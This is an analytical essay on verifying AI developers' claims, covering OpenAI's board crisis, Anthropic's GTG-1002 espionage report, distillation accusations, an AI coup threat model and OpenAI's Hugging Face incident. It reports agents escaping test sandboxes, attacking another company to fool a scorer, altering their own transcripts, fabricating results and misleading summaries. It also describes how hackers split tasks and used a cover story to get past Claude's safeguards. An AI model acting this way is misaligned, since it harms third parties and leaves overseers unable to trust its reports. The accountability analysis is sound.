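Few people saw the memo, partly because of secrecy. Sutskever did not send it to Altman because he feared that Altman "would just find a way to make them disappear", meaning the discussions about Altman's conduct. He used a form of disappearing email because he worried about leaks. These precautions were understandable if he was right about Altman. But every extra person the directors questioned could have alerted Altman, so secrecy also made it harder to confirm the memo's claims, including one that a single call to Kwon could have tested.

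On 17 November 2023 the directors dismissed Altman, announcing that he "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board". Toner later testified that the dismissal had no single cause and that the directors were responding to a pattern of behaviour involving his honesty, candour and resistance to oversight. The directors did not publish examples, so employees and investors had to decide whether to believe them without seeing the evidence.

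Most employees who took a public position sided with Altman, and hundreds signed a letter demanding his return. The letter is poor evidence of whether the staff considered him honest. They had money at stake, because the dismissal coincided with an offer to buy employees' shares, and Microsoft had offered to hire Altman and anyone who left with him. Campbell signed despite her safety concerns because she feared that her colleagues would otherwise end up at Microsoft, which she expected to care less about safety.

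Murati and Sutskever had supplied most of the written case against Altman, but both supported his reinstatement. Murati, whom the directors had made interim chief executive, thought that OpenAI was "at catastrophic risk of falling apart" and pressed the directors for a fuller justification. Sutskever signed the letter and later said that he had been trying to save the company. Altman returned after five days, and Toner and McCauley left the board.

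Sutskever called the process "rushed" and blamed the directors' inexperience. That criticism seems fair, but it is about how the directors acted on the evidence, not whether the evidence was true.

### What the WilmerHale review made public

After Altman's return, a special committee of two new directors, Bret Taylor and Larry Summers, hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate the dismissal. The firm interviewed Sutskever, among others. He testified that he knew of no reason to doubt the independence of Taylor or Summers, but that he had been too far removed from the investigation to judge its integrity.

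OpenAI published a summary of the outcome in March 2024. WilmerHale had concluded that the dismissal resulted from a breakdown of trust between the directors and Altman, not from concerns about product safety or security. It found that the directors had acted within their discretion but that Altman's conduct did not require his removal. OpenAI kept him as chief executive and returned him to the board.

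OpenAI did not publish the interviews, the documents or detailed findings on individual allegations. A reader of the summary cannot tell whether the investigators asked Kwon about GPT-4 Turbo, what he answered, or whether they thought Altman had misled Murati. METR, by comparison, published its objections to Anthropic's survey one by one, so outsiders could see which facts it had checked and which it had taken on trust. Zilis complained at trial that the firm had not told the public what really happened.

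Murati and Campbell could both accept the finding about product safety without accepting that Altman had been truthful about safety reviews. Campbell thought the model in India fairly harmless, and Murati described a management problem. The directors could not rely on what they heard, which would have been a problem even if every OpenAI product had been perfectly safe.

### Who stood to gain from the testimony

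Musk had an obvious interest in discrediting Altman. He wanted the court to remove Altman and Brockman from their posts and undo OpenAI's conversion into a for-profit business, which would have weakened a competitor to his own company, xAI. OpenAI dismissed the lawsuit as sour grapes. Its lawyers argued that Musk had been content with a for-profit OpenAI when he expected to control it, according to Axios' *Musk casts himself as AI's good guy in testimony vs. OpenAI* (2026).

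OpenAI had at least as much to lose. Investors valued it at $852 billion, it was preparing to sell shares to the public, and Altman was defending his job.

Several witnesses had interests that could have affected their evidence. Zilis works for Neuralink, one of Musk's companies, and is the mother of four of his children. Murati runs a rival AI company, Thinking Machines Lab, which gives her a possible motive to damage Altman, but she also criticised the directors' process, which helped him. Sutskever has also founded a rival, but he still held a financial stake in OpenAI and thought it was probably paying his legal fees, so his testimony about Altman's "pattern of lying" went against at least some of his financial interests.

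OpenAI also disputed the wider claim that it had abandoned safety. Miller (2026), in *OpenAI trial concludes with testimony about Musk's outburst during company-wide meeting*, reported that several witnesses rejected the claim. One was the company's "chief futurist", who said Musk had called him a "jackass" for questioning Musk's commitment to AI safety. Under cross-examination, Campbell agreed that OpenAI's approach to safety was probably better than xAI's. This testimony was useful for attacking Musk's motives but had no bearing on whether the legal department had exempted GPT-4 Turbo.

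Musk's side had a similar problem with its expert witness, David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School whom it was paying $1,500 an hour. Schizer said that directors could not accept a chief executive who skipped a safety review and falsely claimed that none was necessary, even if the model turned out to be safe. He was answering a hypothetical question that assumed the facts Molo had to prove, and he offered no evidence for them.

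### What the jury decided

On 18 May 2026, after less than two hours of deliberation, nine jurors unanimously found that Musk had sued too late. Fortune's *Jury rules against Elon Musk in suit against OpenAI* (2026) reported that the limit was three years. The jury's finding was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted it. She said that there was "a substantial amount of evidence" for it and that she had been prepared to dismiss the case immediately. Musk's lawyer reserved the right to appeal.

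The finding defeated both of Musk's claims, breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment. Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring* noted that the jurors therefore never decided whether Microsoft had helped with the alleged breach, or whether Musk had himself behaved improperly by trying to hire away OpenAI's staff, as OpenAI argued in its defence.

The jurors also did not decide whether Altman had misled Murati or the directors. OpenAI won the case without a finding that he had been honest, and Musk's supporters cannot claim that a court confirmed the testimony. Even a verdict on the merits might have left the GPT-4 Turbo episode unresolved, because the claims concerned OpenAI's charitable purpose and the jury could have decided them without choosing between Altman's account and Murati's.

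Journalists had published the allegation about the safety review before the trial, but in the lawsuit Murati gave her account under oath and Sutskever had to explain where his had come from. This evidence emerged more than two years after the directors dismissed Altman, and only because a wealthy competitor had his own reasons for suing. No internal audit or protected report by an employee had revealed it.

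## Developers' claims about attackers and rivals: the GTG-1002 espionage report

In November 2025, Anthropic announced that Chinese state hackers had used its model Claude to break into companies and government agencies. Anthropic held the records of what the hackers did with Claude, but it published its conclusions with almost none of the underlying evidence. Murati could check what Altman had told her by asking Kwon, but readers of Anthropic's announcement had nobody comparable to ask.

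### What Anthropic reported

Anthropic labelled the hackers GTG-1002, with "GTG" short for "Generative Threat Group". According to its report *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), Anthropic noticed them in mid-September 2025 and spent the next ten days tracing their activity, banning accounts and notifying affected organisations. The hackers had aimed at roughly 30 targets, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and Anthropic confirmed "a handful" of successful break-ins.

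The hackers had built a software framework around Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. An operator entered a target, and the framework divided the attack into small tasks that looked harmless individually, such as scanning a network or testing a password. The operators also claimed to work for legitimate security firms that were testing defences. Claude looked for weaknesses, wrote code to exploit them, collected passwords and sorted stolen data by its intelligence value. People approved the important steps, such as moving from scanning to breaking in. In one example, Claude worked for one to four hours and the operator for two to ten minutes.

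Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work in the GTG-1002 campaign, which it believed was the first documented cyberattack carried out at scale largely without human intervention. It also disclosed that Claude frequently exaggerated its findings and sometimes made them up, for instance by claiming to have obtained passwords that didn't work, so the operators had to check its results.

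### What Anthropic saw and what it inferred

Anthropic could read the hackers' requests and Claude's answers, and it knew when each was sent and from which account. These records are good evidence of how the hackers fooled Claude and what they asked it to do, but much weaker evidence of what happened on the victims' computers, because Claude's claims of success were unreliable. Anthropic wrote that it had "validated" the successful break-ins but did not explain how. It may have asked the victims. It also used Claude extensively to analyse the data from the investigation and did not describe how its staff checked that analysis.

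The figure of 80 to 90 per cent is an inference from the speed, volume and pattern of requests. At the peak, Claude handled several operations per second, far too fast for a person typing. This is a sound reason to think the attack was automated, but it doesn't show which decisions were Claude's and which were built into the human-written framework that controlled the order of the steps. Anthropic could probably have used the content of the requests to tell them apart, but it published no breakdown.

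The report also did not define the unit of work. Measured by time, Claude's share in the report's two worked examples would be between 86 and 99 per cent. That share would fall if the time spent building the framework were included. Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat-intelligence team, called building it the hardest part and "human intensive" in CyberScoop's *China's 'autonomous' AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work*. In a shorter announcement with the same title as the full report, Anthropic wrote that AI had performed 80 to 90 per cent "of the campaign", not just of its tactical work. This is a bigger claim because the campaign also included building the framework and choosing the targets, which people did.

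The announcement also contained an error that made the attack look far faster than it was. The original version described "thousands of requests per second", which Anthropic corrected the next day to "thousands of requests, often multiple per second". The prompt, public correction suggests carelessness more than deception.

Press coverage added to the confusion. Firstpost reported that Claude could perform "thousands of actions per second", and CyberScoop described at least 30 breaches, although Anthropic had counted 30 targets and only a handful of breaches. Malpedia's *GTG-1002*, an entry in a catalogue of malware, describes an 18-month campaign focused on military and energy data. Neither detail comes from Anthropic's report. A legislator who learned about the campaign secondhand could easily have thought it was larger than Anthropic had claimed.

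### The grounds for blaming China

Anthropic's full report stated that the group was Chinese and state-sponsored. In the announcement, the company said it had "high confidence" in this. It gave no grounds in either document.

Klein gave CyberScoop some of the evidence that pointed to China. He said the hackers' infrastructure and behaviour overlapped with those of earlier Chinese state groups, and their targets matched what China's Ministry of State Security would probably want. They mostly worked from nine to six, took weekends off and appeared to stop for a Chinese holiday. Klein said he could not disclose all of the evidence.

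Overlapping infrastructure is potentially the strongest of these grounds, because hackers often reuse servers and habits. But outsiders would need the server addresses to check it. The working hours are weaker evidence, since a private contractor or an organised criminal in that time zone might work the same hours.

Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, thought that parts of the story did not fit a group concerned only with espionage. She pointed out that Chinese state hackers could use private models of their own and should have expected an American company to catch them. She suggested that they wanted publicity, to show Washington what they could do. Perhaps they did, but Claude may also have been the best tool available, and the hackers may have thought it was worth the risk of being caught.

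### What threat reports normally contain

Security companies usually publish indicators of compromise, which are traces an attacker leaves behind, such as web domains, internet addresses and hashes (short codes that identify particular files). According to an offensive-security specialist who writes as djnn, quoted by the technology news site The Stack, a typical report also names the attackers' tools, matches their techniques to the public catalogue MITRE ATT&CK and recommends defences.

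A company can use these details to search its own records for the same addresses and files, and may discover a break-in it had missed. Other security firms can compare the traces with those of groups they already follow, which is often the only way outsiders can check who was responsible.

Proofpoint, a security company, released this kind of evidence when it accused a China-aligned group of trying to break into the accounts of US experts on AI policy. Help Net Security's *Chinese spies impersonate White House, Anthropic figures to phish AI policy experts* (2026) lists fake web domains from Proofpoint's research, including misspellings of the Heritage Foundation's name. It also names the group's usual domain registrar and the service that hides its servers. A think tank could immediately search its email for those domains, and rival firms can use the details to test Proofpoint's judgement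 that the hackers were probably serving Chinese intelligence.

Anthropic's report on GTG-1002 included no indicators of compromise. It could not have included many malware samples, because the hackers relied overwhelmingly on open-source tools. But Anthropic did not name the tools or give addresses for the servers the hackers used.

### The critics and Anthropic's replies

Kevin Beaumont, a British security researcher, complained that the techniques were all standard and that existing defences could detect them. "In terms of actionable intelligence, there's nothing in the report," he wrote. He also suspected that Anthropic had left out indicators to avoid being "called out", according to BleepingComputer's *Anthropic claims of Claude AI-automated cyberattacks met with doubt* (2025). Daniel Card, another researcher, called the report "marketing guff". BleepingComputer asked Anthropic for technical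 information and received no answer.

Jen Easterly, a former director of the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, was more sympathetic. She gave Anthropic credit for disclosing the attack, but said defenders still did not know which tasks AI had really accelerated, where it had made things up or how often people had stepped in.

In response to the complaint about indicators, Klein told CyberScoop that Anthropic had shared them with technology firms, research labs and others that had information-sharing agreements with it, but "it's just not something that we wanted to share with the general public". This helps the recipients defend themselves, and they could presumably object if the indicators were worthless. It doesn't help a hospital or a small government agency without an agreement, and the public doesn't know who the recipients are or what they concluded.

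A company can have good reasons for secrecy, such as protecting victims or hiding how it catches attackers. But that secrecy can also keep a weak claim from being scrutinized, as happened with the US assessments of Iraqi weapons before the 2003 invasion.

Klein conceded much of the charge of exaggeration. He estimated that the work would have taken a team of about ten people without Claude, but said a human operator was still necessary and that the attack was "not fully automatic or fully agentic". Anthropic's own diagram of the attack has at least four points at which a person checks Claude's output or sends Claude back to work. The headline claim of a largely autonomous attack is defensible if it means that Claude did most of the labour, but it could mislead readers into thinking that Claude ran the operation.

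Anthropic had overstated its models' hacking abilities before. In 2024 its chief information security officer, Jason Clinton, claimed that an earlier Claude model could find complex security flaws with "trivial prompting". The researcher Sean Heelan pointed out that the model appeared to have invented the flaw in Clinton's example and the fix for it. Clinton replied that he had written for a broad, non-expert audience, The Stack reported.

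Anthropic also had a commercial interest in the GTG-1002 report, in which it urged security teams to use AI for defence and presented Claude as crucial for that work. However, the publicity was not all flattering, because Anthropic also admitted that its product had helped spies and that a simple cover story had defeated its safeguards.

The critics showed that the public report was of little use to defenders and that its most quoted figure was vague. They did not show that Anthropic had invented the campaign or blamed the wrong country. The report gave readers who distrusted the company no reason to change their minds, but a claim that outsiders cannot check may still be true, and Anthropic was in the best position to know.

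### Nearly a year later

No government, named victim or other security company appears to have published independent confirmation of the campaign. Victims often keep quiet to protect their reputations, and governments may keep their evidence secret, so the lack of confirmation is not strong evidence against Anthropic's account. The Chinese government denied any link to the group, according to an article reposted by the AI Incident Database, but it would probably do so whether or not a link existed.

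In September 2026, Anthropic published *Detecting and countering misuse of AI*, a much longer account of hacking, fraud and propaganda involving Claude. It mentions the 2025 campaign only in passing and adds no evidence about it. It refers to a "suspected state-sponsored campaign", which is weaker than the earlier "high confidence", though Anthropic did not say that it had changed its assessment.

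Anthropic handled several newer cases better. It published indicators of compromise for a group it linked to Russian espionage, the names of the group's malware, and the alias of one of its operators. Microsoft had already described the group's method of attacking hotel Wi-Fi users, so outsiders had a second source for part of Anthropic's account. *Anthropic caught Russia-linked spies using Claude in hacking operations* (Martin, 2026) reported that security experts largely applauded the publication, though Anthropic gave no overall figures for how much misuse it was detecting.

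The newer cases make the technical claim about GTG-1002 more believable. Anthropic described several attackers, including criminals and a lone political activist, whose attacks ran for hours or days with little human input. Most of these accounts come from Anthropic itself, so they are not independent, but others can use the indicators to check parts of them.

Anthropic's new cases also complicate the attribution of GTG-1002 to China. The company warned investigators that an attack's sophistication no longer reliably indicated who was behind it. In one case, Chinese-speaking hackers scouted foreign government networks and collected material in line with state intelligence priorities. Anthropic identified two of them as undergraduates. Targets of interest to Beijing therefore do not prove state sponsorship, although Klein's case for GTG-1002 also rested on infrastructure and on evidence he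 withheld.

### From a company's report to a policy argument

The 2025 report became part of the debate over AI regulation within days. When US senator Chris Murphy responded to the incident, Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, told him he was being "played by people who want regulatory capture". The Stack reported that LeCun accused Anthropic of using dubious studies to get open-source models "regulated out of existence".

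The report's text offers little support for LeCun's claim about Anthropic's motives. Anthropic called for better detection, information sharing and safeguards, and did not propose a law or single out open models. A company can still benefit from public fear without asking for a law. But LeCun also had an interest, because Meta had released open models, and he presented no evidence about Anthropic's motives.

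### Accusations against Chinese rivals

Developers also ask policymakers to believe claims about their competitors. In 2026 the main accusation was that Chinese companies had copied American models through distillation, in which a developer trains one model on the answers of another. Developers routinely do this with their own models. Lichtenberg (2026) placed the dispute within a years-long debate over the line between fraud and standard industry practice.

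In a memo of 12 February to a US House committee on China, OpenAI accused the Chinese developer DeepSeek of trying to "free-ride" on American work, according to TechInformed. Later that month, Anthropic made a similar accusation against DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Says DeepSeek, MiniMax Distilled AI Models for Gains* (2026) reported more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, made through thousands of fraudulent accounts.

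This time Anthropic gave some evidence for its claims. It said it had linked one campaign to Moonshot partly because data attached to the requests matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. It also said MiniMax had moved nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of the model's release.

In September Anthropic accused seven Chinese developers, including the original three. It attributed more than 151 million exchanges between May and July to Alibaba alone. It also alleged that Moonshot had secretly passed almost 300,000 customer requests to Claude over ten days and presented Claude's answers to customers as those of its own model, Kimi.

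Anthropic was in a better position to know about this than about the victims of GTG-1002, because the alleged copying took place on its own service. But it had to establish three further things:

- **Who controlled the accounts.** The users hid behind false identities and intermediaries, and the matching staff profiles were one way of seeing through them.
- **Whether a rival trained on the answers.** Anthropic could not look inside a competitor's data centre, but it said that one of the seven, SenseTime, had used Claude to write its distillation software and monitor training runs. If so, Anthropic's logs may contain direct evidence.
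- **How much the copying helped.** A count of exchanges cannot settle this. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* noted that the published figures did not measure the role of distillation in China's wider AI sector.

Anthropic published the totals, the number of accounts and descriptions of the methods, but not the account records or logs that would let an outsider confirm them. It named three versions of Alibaba's Qwen model that had allegedly benefited, but did not say which versions of Kimi had.

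That omission matters because US officials had already accused Moonshot of stealing American technology to make Kimi K3. In July, researchers objected that the evidence was lacking, and some pointed to the model's technical innovations, according to *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026). Anthropic's later account supports a general accusation against Moonshot but does not settle where K3's abilities came from.

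These claims are better corroborated than those about GTG-1002. On 30 September OpenAI said it had disrupted a campaign on its own service involving more than 15,000 users, and attributed a core group to people linked to Moonshot. Two companies with separate logs have now accused the same rival, though both would gain if the US government restricted it. US agencies also accused six Chinese companies in an advisory on 8 September. The advisory adds more if the agencies had their own evidence than if they relied on the developers' findings.

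Moonshot has denied building its models through distillation. *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026), an article in the Chinese state-run Global Times, quoted Tian Feng, who called the allegations an attempt to hold back China's progress. Tian once ran a research institute at SenseTime, which Anthropic accused three months later.

Some commentators began to present the claims as fact. An article in Just Security said it was "now clear" that China's gains in efficiency "did not rest on engineering alone", and cited the American companies' disclosures. That may be right, but a legislator reading the article would not learn that the evidence remained with the companies making the accusations.

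The newest allegation has even less published support. Anonymous sources say DeepSeek and Moonshot relied heavily on the outputs of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to train their latest models. International Business Times UK's *DeepSeek and Moonshot AI Accused of Copying GPT-6 Astra Capabilities* noted that nobody had independently published server logs, account records or training data to establish this, and that similar answers from two models would not prove it.

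These claims could also strengthen a marginal risk analysis, in which Anthropic cites the danger from rivals to justify going ahead. Anthropic argues that its safeguards do not carry over to models distilled from Claude, which would make rivals' models more dangerous.

### Exclusive access and the risk of a coup

A threat from spies or rivals can also be a reason to restrict a powerful model to very few people. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a paper from the research organisation Forethought, argues that this could become dangerous if AI surpassed the best human experts at weapons design, strategy, persuasion and hacking. The argument depends on systems far more capable than those of 2025.

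Leaders who want to seize power normally need soldiers, officials and engineers to cooperate, and any of them can refuse or warn others. Forethought argues that advanced AI could remove this obstacle in three ways. AI workers that obey one leader could replace people, a developer could build secret loyalties into systems that others later rely on, or a few people could gain sole access to the strongest models. That group might design weapons without human staff who could expose the project, or hack a military's autonomous systems and take control of them.

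Forethought expects that company executives or government officials could demand such access "on security or productivity grounds". Its summary does not discuss whether they might invent or inflate a threat to get it. In a hypothetical case that extends the argument this way, a chief executive tells the board that foreign spies are close to stealing a new model, so only five people should be able to use it. The directors see a summary but not the logs, because wider circulation might alert the spies. If AI systems had written the assessment, perhaps no human analyst would know that the evidence was weak.

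There is no evidence that any AI developer has done this. Real spies do target these companies, and limiting access is often a sensible response. Forethought recommends strong security, but wants it to work against senior executives as well as outsiders. It also wants developers to share information about their models' abilities and give several independent groups access to them. In the hypothetical case, those groups could check what the five people were able to do with the model, even if they could not verify the threat from the spies.

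## How outsiders examined OpenAI's Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into another company's computers. OpenAI let three outside researchers read the records of this incident and publish their own account, whereas Anthropic had shared its evidence about GTG-1002 only with selected partners.

The agents, AI models working on tasks by themselves, were taking a test of hacking ability called ExploitGym. OpenAI intended each of them to work alone and without internet access. About 1,200 exchanged messages on an improvised message board, and about 700 of those joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Agents also compromised parts of OpenAI's research systems. In *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead*, OpenAI attributed the incident mainly to an internal-only research model. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in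 on 16 July without knowing who was behind it, and OpenAI identified its own models as the source five days later, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

### The terms of the investigation

The outside account is *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies AI safety. They spent six days at OpenAI over three visits.

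OpenAI chose the period the investigators could study, 26 June to 13 July. It said that on 26 June a model first gained administrator access to the software the agents later used for their messages, and that the last meaningful attack on Hugging Face took place on 13 July. The transcripts supported the end date, but the investigators had no mandate to check the start date.

The outside investigators agreed with OpenAI to examine seven questions: which models took part, what instructions the agents had, what they did and in what order, how they reasoned, whether they concealed their actions, how they worked together, and whether the test itself had contributed. Six resembled questions METR had already proposed for such investigations. OpenAI asked for the question about the test. Finding that the test had contributed would shift some of the blame to it from OpenAI's models, but the question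 was fair because the agents that started looking for ways to cheat had usually received tasks that were accidentally impossible.

Everything else was out of scope, including OpenAI's safeguards, the full extent of the break-in, the company's own inquiry and its plans to prevent a repeat. The investigators also did not examine how the behaviour arose in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern, or whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances.

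The outside examiners received about 1,300 transcripts, each recording one agent's actions and reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files from the message board. They also spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers. They could ask OpenAI for more data but could not search its systems. They also could not run the internal model that had done most of the damage, because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it. OpenAI said its own researchers could not use the model either.

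The investigators took no fee but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000 by their estimate, to analyse the material. They therefore depended on OpenAI for their analysis as well as for access to the building. Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens (the word fragments that language models process), too much for three people to read in six days. The investigators delegated much of the reading to AI agents, whose judgement they described as significantly worse than that of human researchers. OpenAI provided GPT-5.6 Sol for this work, and copies of the same model had taken part in the incident.

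### Why the investigators went back

OpenAI originally planned a single visit, from the evening of 29 July to the evening of 31 July. The investigators had about 285 transcripts for this visit and the next, on 5 and 6 August. OpenAI had assembled the transcripts by searching for signs of the intrusion.

A collection like that is useful for reconstructing an attack, but it is a poor guide to how typical the attackers were, because an agent that used the message board and refused to attack anybody would be less likely to appear in it. The investigators asked how OpenAI had built the collection and described its gaps in a second private report. OpenAI then invited them back on 15 and 16 August and gave them 1,196 transcripts, many of them new. It had selected these with a simple search for agents that had used the main message board.

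Wijk and colleagues used the larger collection to measure how many agents took part. Of the 533 agents active on the board while the attack was gathering pace, more than 90 per cent quickly joined in. A participation rate from the earlier transcripts would have meant little, because OpenAI had picked them for signs of an attack.

During the third visit, the investigators also corrected a misreading. They had assumed that a word recurring in the messages referred to a project phase, but it was the name of an agent that had organised much of the work. If they had published after the planned two days, they could have misled readers about who had coordinated the agents, without anyone at OpenAI or METR intending it.

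To test whether the final collection was complete, they drew 100 messages at random and looked for the transcript of the agent that had written each one. They concluded that they had the vast majority of the relevant activity. But some earlier experiments used the smaller collection, and they did not have time to repeat all of them.

OpenAI copied the message board on 20 July, but by its own account agents had gained administrator permissions over the system that stored it by 19 July, so they could have deleted or edited messages. Wijk and colleagues thought this unlikely to have changed the record materially, but they could not check because OpenAI's cut-off of 13 July left them without transcripts from those later days. The cut-off limited what they could say about the following week and also made them less certain about evidence from the week they were allowed to study.

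### What the redaction statement tells a reader

OpenAI agreed at the start that the investigators could describe the general scope and terms of their work, but it could redact any other non-public information. The investigators state at the top of the report, in a one-sentence "redaction summary statement", that except where the text notes otherwise, OpenAI "redacted no additional information that was important to our conclusions".

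This means that wherever OpenAI removed something important, it and the investigators had agreed on wording to tell readers so. For example, OpenAI allowed only thirty verbatim excerpts of the agents' reasoning, although the private report had contained more than a hundred. The investigators paraphrased some of the others and marked the paraphrases. If the two sides had failed to agree on how to describe an important redaction, the statement at the top would have had to show that something was missing.

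The statement is useful because it lets readers infer something from silence, but it covers only what a company removed from the finished text, not files the company never handed over. Readers also have to trust the investigators' judgement of what was important.

A statement about redactions reveals little about how deep an investigation went. METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) disclosed that Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted any part of it, but made no redactions. However, the review was fairly light and based only on the company's internal Risk Report.

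METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) had far better access but a much worse redaction statement. Anthropic let METR share its main conclusions about risk but removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR estimated that Anthropic's models had been improving 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, and attributed most of the acceleration to AI. Readers can see that METR examined the matter closely but cannot retrace much of its reasoning.

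### How the findings compare with OpenAI's report

OpenAI published its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* on 26 August, the same day the outside report came out. OpenAI's report covers much more, including why the safeguards failed and what the company would change.

The two reports broadly agree on the events they both describe. Both present the internal research model as the main actor and describe agents communicating through channels they were not supposed to use. This agreement is weaker confirmation than it would be if the reports were independent, because the investigators worked from data that OpenAI had supplied, and OpenAI acknowledged that their assessment had informed its own analysis.

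The outside investigation changed the explanation of why the agents attacked. In July, OpenAI had reported that they broke into Hugging Face to steal solutions to the test, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents were mainly trying to find out how the automatic scorer worked. Many had already decided that their tasks were impossible, so they wanted to pass by fooling the scorer. Locking away the answers would therefore not have removed the agents' main reason for attacking.

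OpenAI's most damaging admissions were about matters the outsiders had no permission to investigate. Axios reported in *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) that the company had missed several warning signs that its models were exploiting security flaws and escaping their test environments, and had failed to act on others. CyberScoop reported that the behaviour had emerged more than two months before the break-in, and that OpenAI considered the incident as much a failure of alignment (getting models to act as people intend) as of security.

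A company that volunteers its failures deserves some credit for candour. These admissions are more believable than a claim that everything had gone well, but they could still be incomplete. An investigator would need staff messages and incident logs from May and June to learn who saw the warnings, what they told their managers and whether anybody told the directors. Wijk and colleagues worked mostly with transcripts from 7 July onwards.

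OpenAI also engaged the security company CrowdStrike to validate key findings, and OpenAI (2026) had announced in July that its Safety and Security Committee would oversee the review. However, the METR and Redwood researchers did not see OpenAI's report before publication, and checking its claims was outside their remit. A director or legislator who reads that OpenAI "worked with METR and Redwood Research" could easily assume that the researchers had endorsed the company's account of its own conduct, when they had examined only the behaviour of its agents.

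### A good precedent or a narrow one

Wijk and colleagues called the exercise "an excellent precedent" for investigating such incidents. They had reasons to be pleased. OpenAI brought them in while its own inquiry was still running, answered their questions and produced more data when they found gaps. The newsletter Platformer pointed out that OpenAI was not required to make this level of detail public. (US reporting duties for AI developers remain light.)

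Critics thought the team was far too small and the scope far too narrow. They also objected that nobody outside OpenAI was investigating the agents' takeover of parts of the company's own systems. Some refused to call the report independent, because OpenAI could redact it and decide whether to invite the team back.

METR's standards support part of this criticism. On 28 July, a day before it agreed terms with OpenAI, METR published its view of what a thorough investigation needs. According to The Decoder's summary, outsiders should be able to run every model involved, read complete transcripts or environments, interview staff and search the training data for similar behaviour. METR acknowledged that this could take weeks or months and that a narrower inquiry could establish the basic facts sooner. In the OpenAI investigation, the investigators interviewed staff and eventually got most of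 the transcripts, but they did not get access to the main model or the training data.

This was a valuable first inquiry. It corrected the apparent motive for the attack within six weeks and made public some of the agents' reasoning, which OpenAI's report hardly quoted. But the critics have the better argument about precedent, because another developer could offer the same terms, choose dates that exclude the weeks when its staff ignored warnings, and truthfully announce that independent researchers had investigated. OpenAI itself disclosed the weeks when its staff ignored warnings, but the terms did not require it to.

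The investigators disclosed in a footnote that they had been "consciously aware" that a report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders after future incidents, and that this had affected judgement calls during drafting, editing and redaction. They stood by their substantive claims. After OpenAI commented on the draft, they also made corrections and changed its structure, emphasis, clarity and tone.

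Such pressure was only a possibility in METR's reviews of Anthropic, but here the investigators confirmed it. It came more from their hopes for future access than from any demand by OpenAI. Their admission is unusually honest, but they don't identify the passages they would have written differently, so readers know to expect some softening but not where. Declining a fee did not remove the pressure, since METR's work depends on good relations with the companies it examines.

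Outsiders later looked at one of the excluded subjects. In October, METR published the results of a three-week exercise in which one of its staff and a Redwood employee tried to defeat the systems OpenAI uses to monitor agents internally. They found several new vulnerabilities. The exercise provided useful evidence about OpenAI's safeguards but did not establish what staff had known before the attack.

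### Evidence that no person falsified

The distinction between honest error, shaping, selective presentation and fabrication assumes that a person produced the evidence. In the Hugging Face case, the agents themselves had altered parts of about 7 per cent of the transcripts that Wijk and colleagues examined, though only on a small scale as far as the researchers could see.

If an engineer quoted an altered passage and a safety committee relied on the engineer, both would be making honest errors, but the record would still be false. An auditor who searched everybody's emails for a dishonest employee would find nothing. METR therefore argued in October that developers should treat the tools that record agents' behaviour as critical to security.

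The AI agents that helped with the investigation could also distort the evidence. In one run, an agent had submitted a malicious change to a private Hugging Face project under a harmless description. The AI agent that summarised the run did not make clear that this was malicious and deceptive. A second AI agent, asked by the investigators to review the summary, suggested that it might have overstated the problem. The investigators did not see either the summarising agent or the reviewing agent lie outright, and had no specific evidence that they had played down the deception on purpose. The summary was still misleading, and a busy reader would have had no reason to check the transcript.

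Other developers have had similar problems. METR's Frontier Risk Report of May 2026 drew on material from Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI and documented 44 incidents in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions. According to The Decoder, some agents invented results and some tried to hide what they had done.

In September 2026, OpenAI disclosed six more incidents under a new framework for reporting misaligned behaviour. Its models had concealed errors and made up data, according to The Irish Times' *‘You do not answer to corporations or governments’* (2026). Six incidents that OpenAI chose to publish do not establish how often this happens. But developers increasingly use models to run experiments and write up results. If a model invents a figure and a researcher copies it into a risk report, the report will contain fabricated evidence that its human authors believe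 is real.

### Anthropic's changed explanation

Anthropic faced a related problem when it explained its own hacking incidents. During security tests, four Claude models gained access to other organisations' systems. The instructions said the models had no internet access, but a configuration mistake left them connected. When Anthropic disclosed three of the incidents on 30 July, it described them as closer to operational failures. It said Claude appeared to have attacked real targets because the model believed they were part of a simulation.

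Anthropic based that explanation on Claude's written reasoning, which repeatedly described the internet as simulated. It later tested the explanation by restarting the model Claude Mythos 5 from points within the incident and editing the evidence it saw. Clearer signs that the systems were real made the model more likely to acknowledge possible harm but did not meaningfully change what it did, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

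Anthropic now thinks that Claude's reasoning was biased towards conclusions that let it continue the task, and that the model was reckless. The company wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs "based solely on what Claude said it believed", and said it had been trying to disclose the incidents quickly. This looks like an honest error, but it was also a reassuring one, because a bad network setting is easier to fix than a model that ignores signs of real harm.

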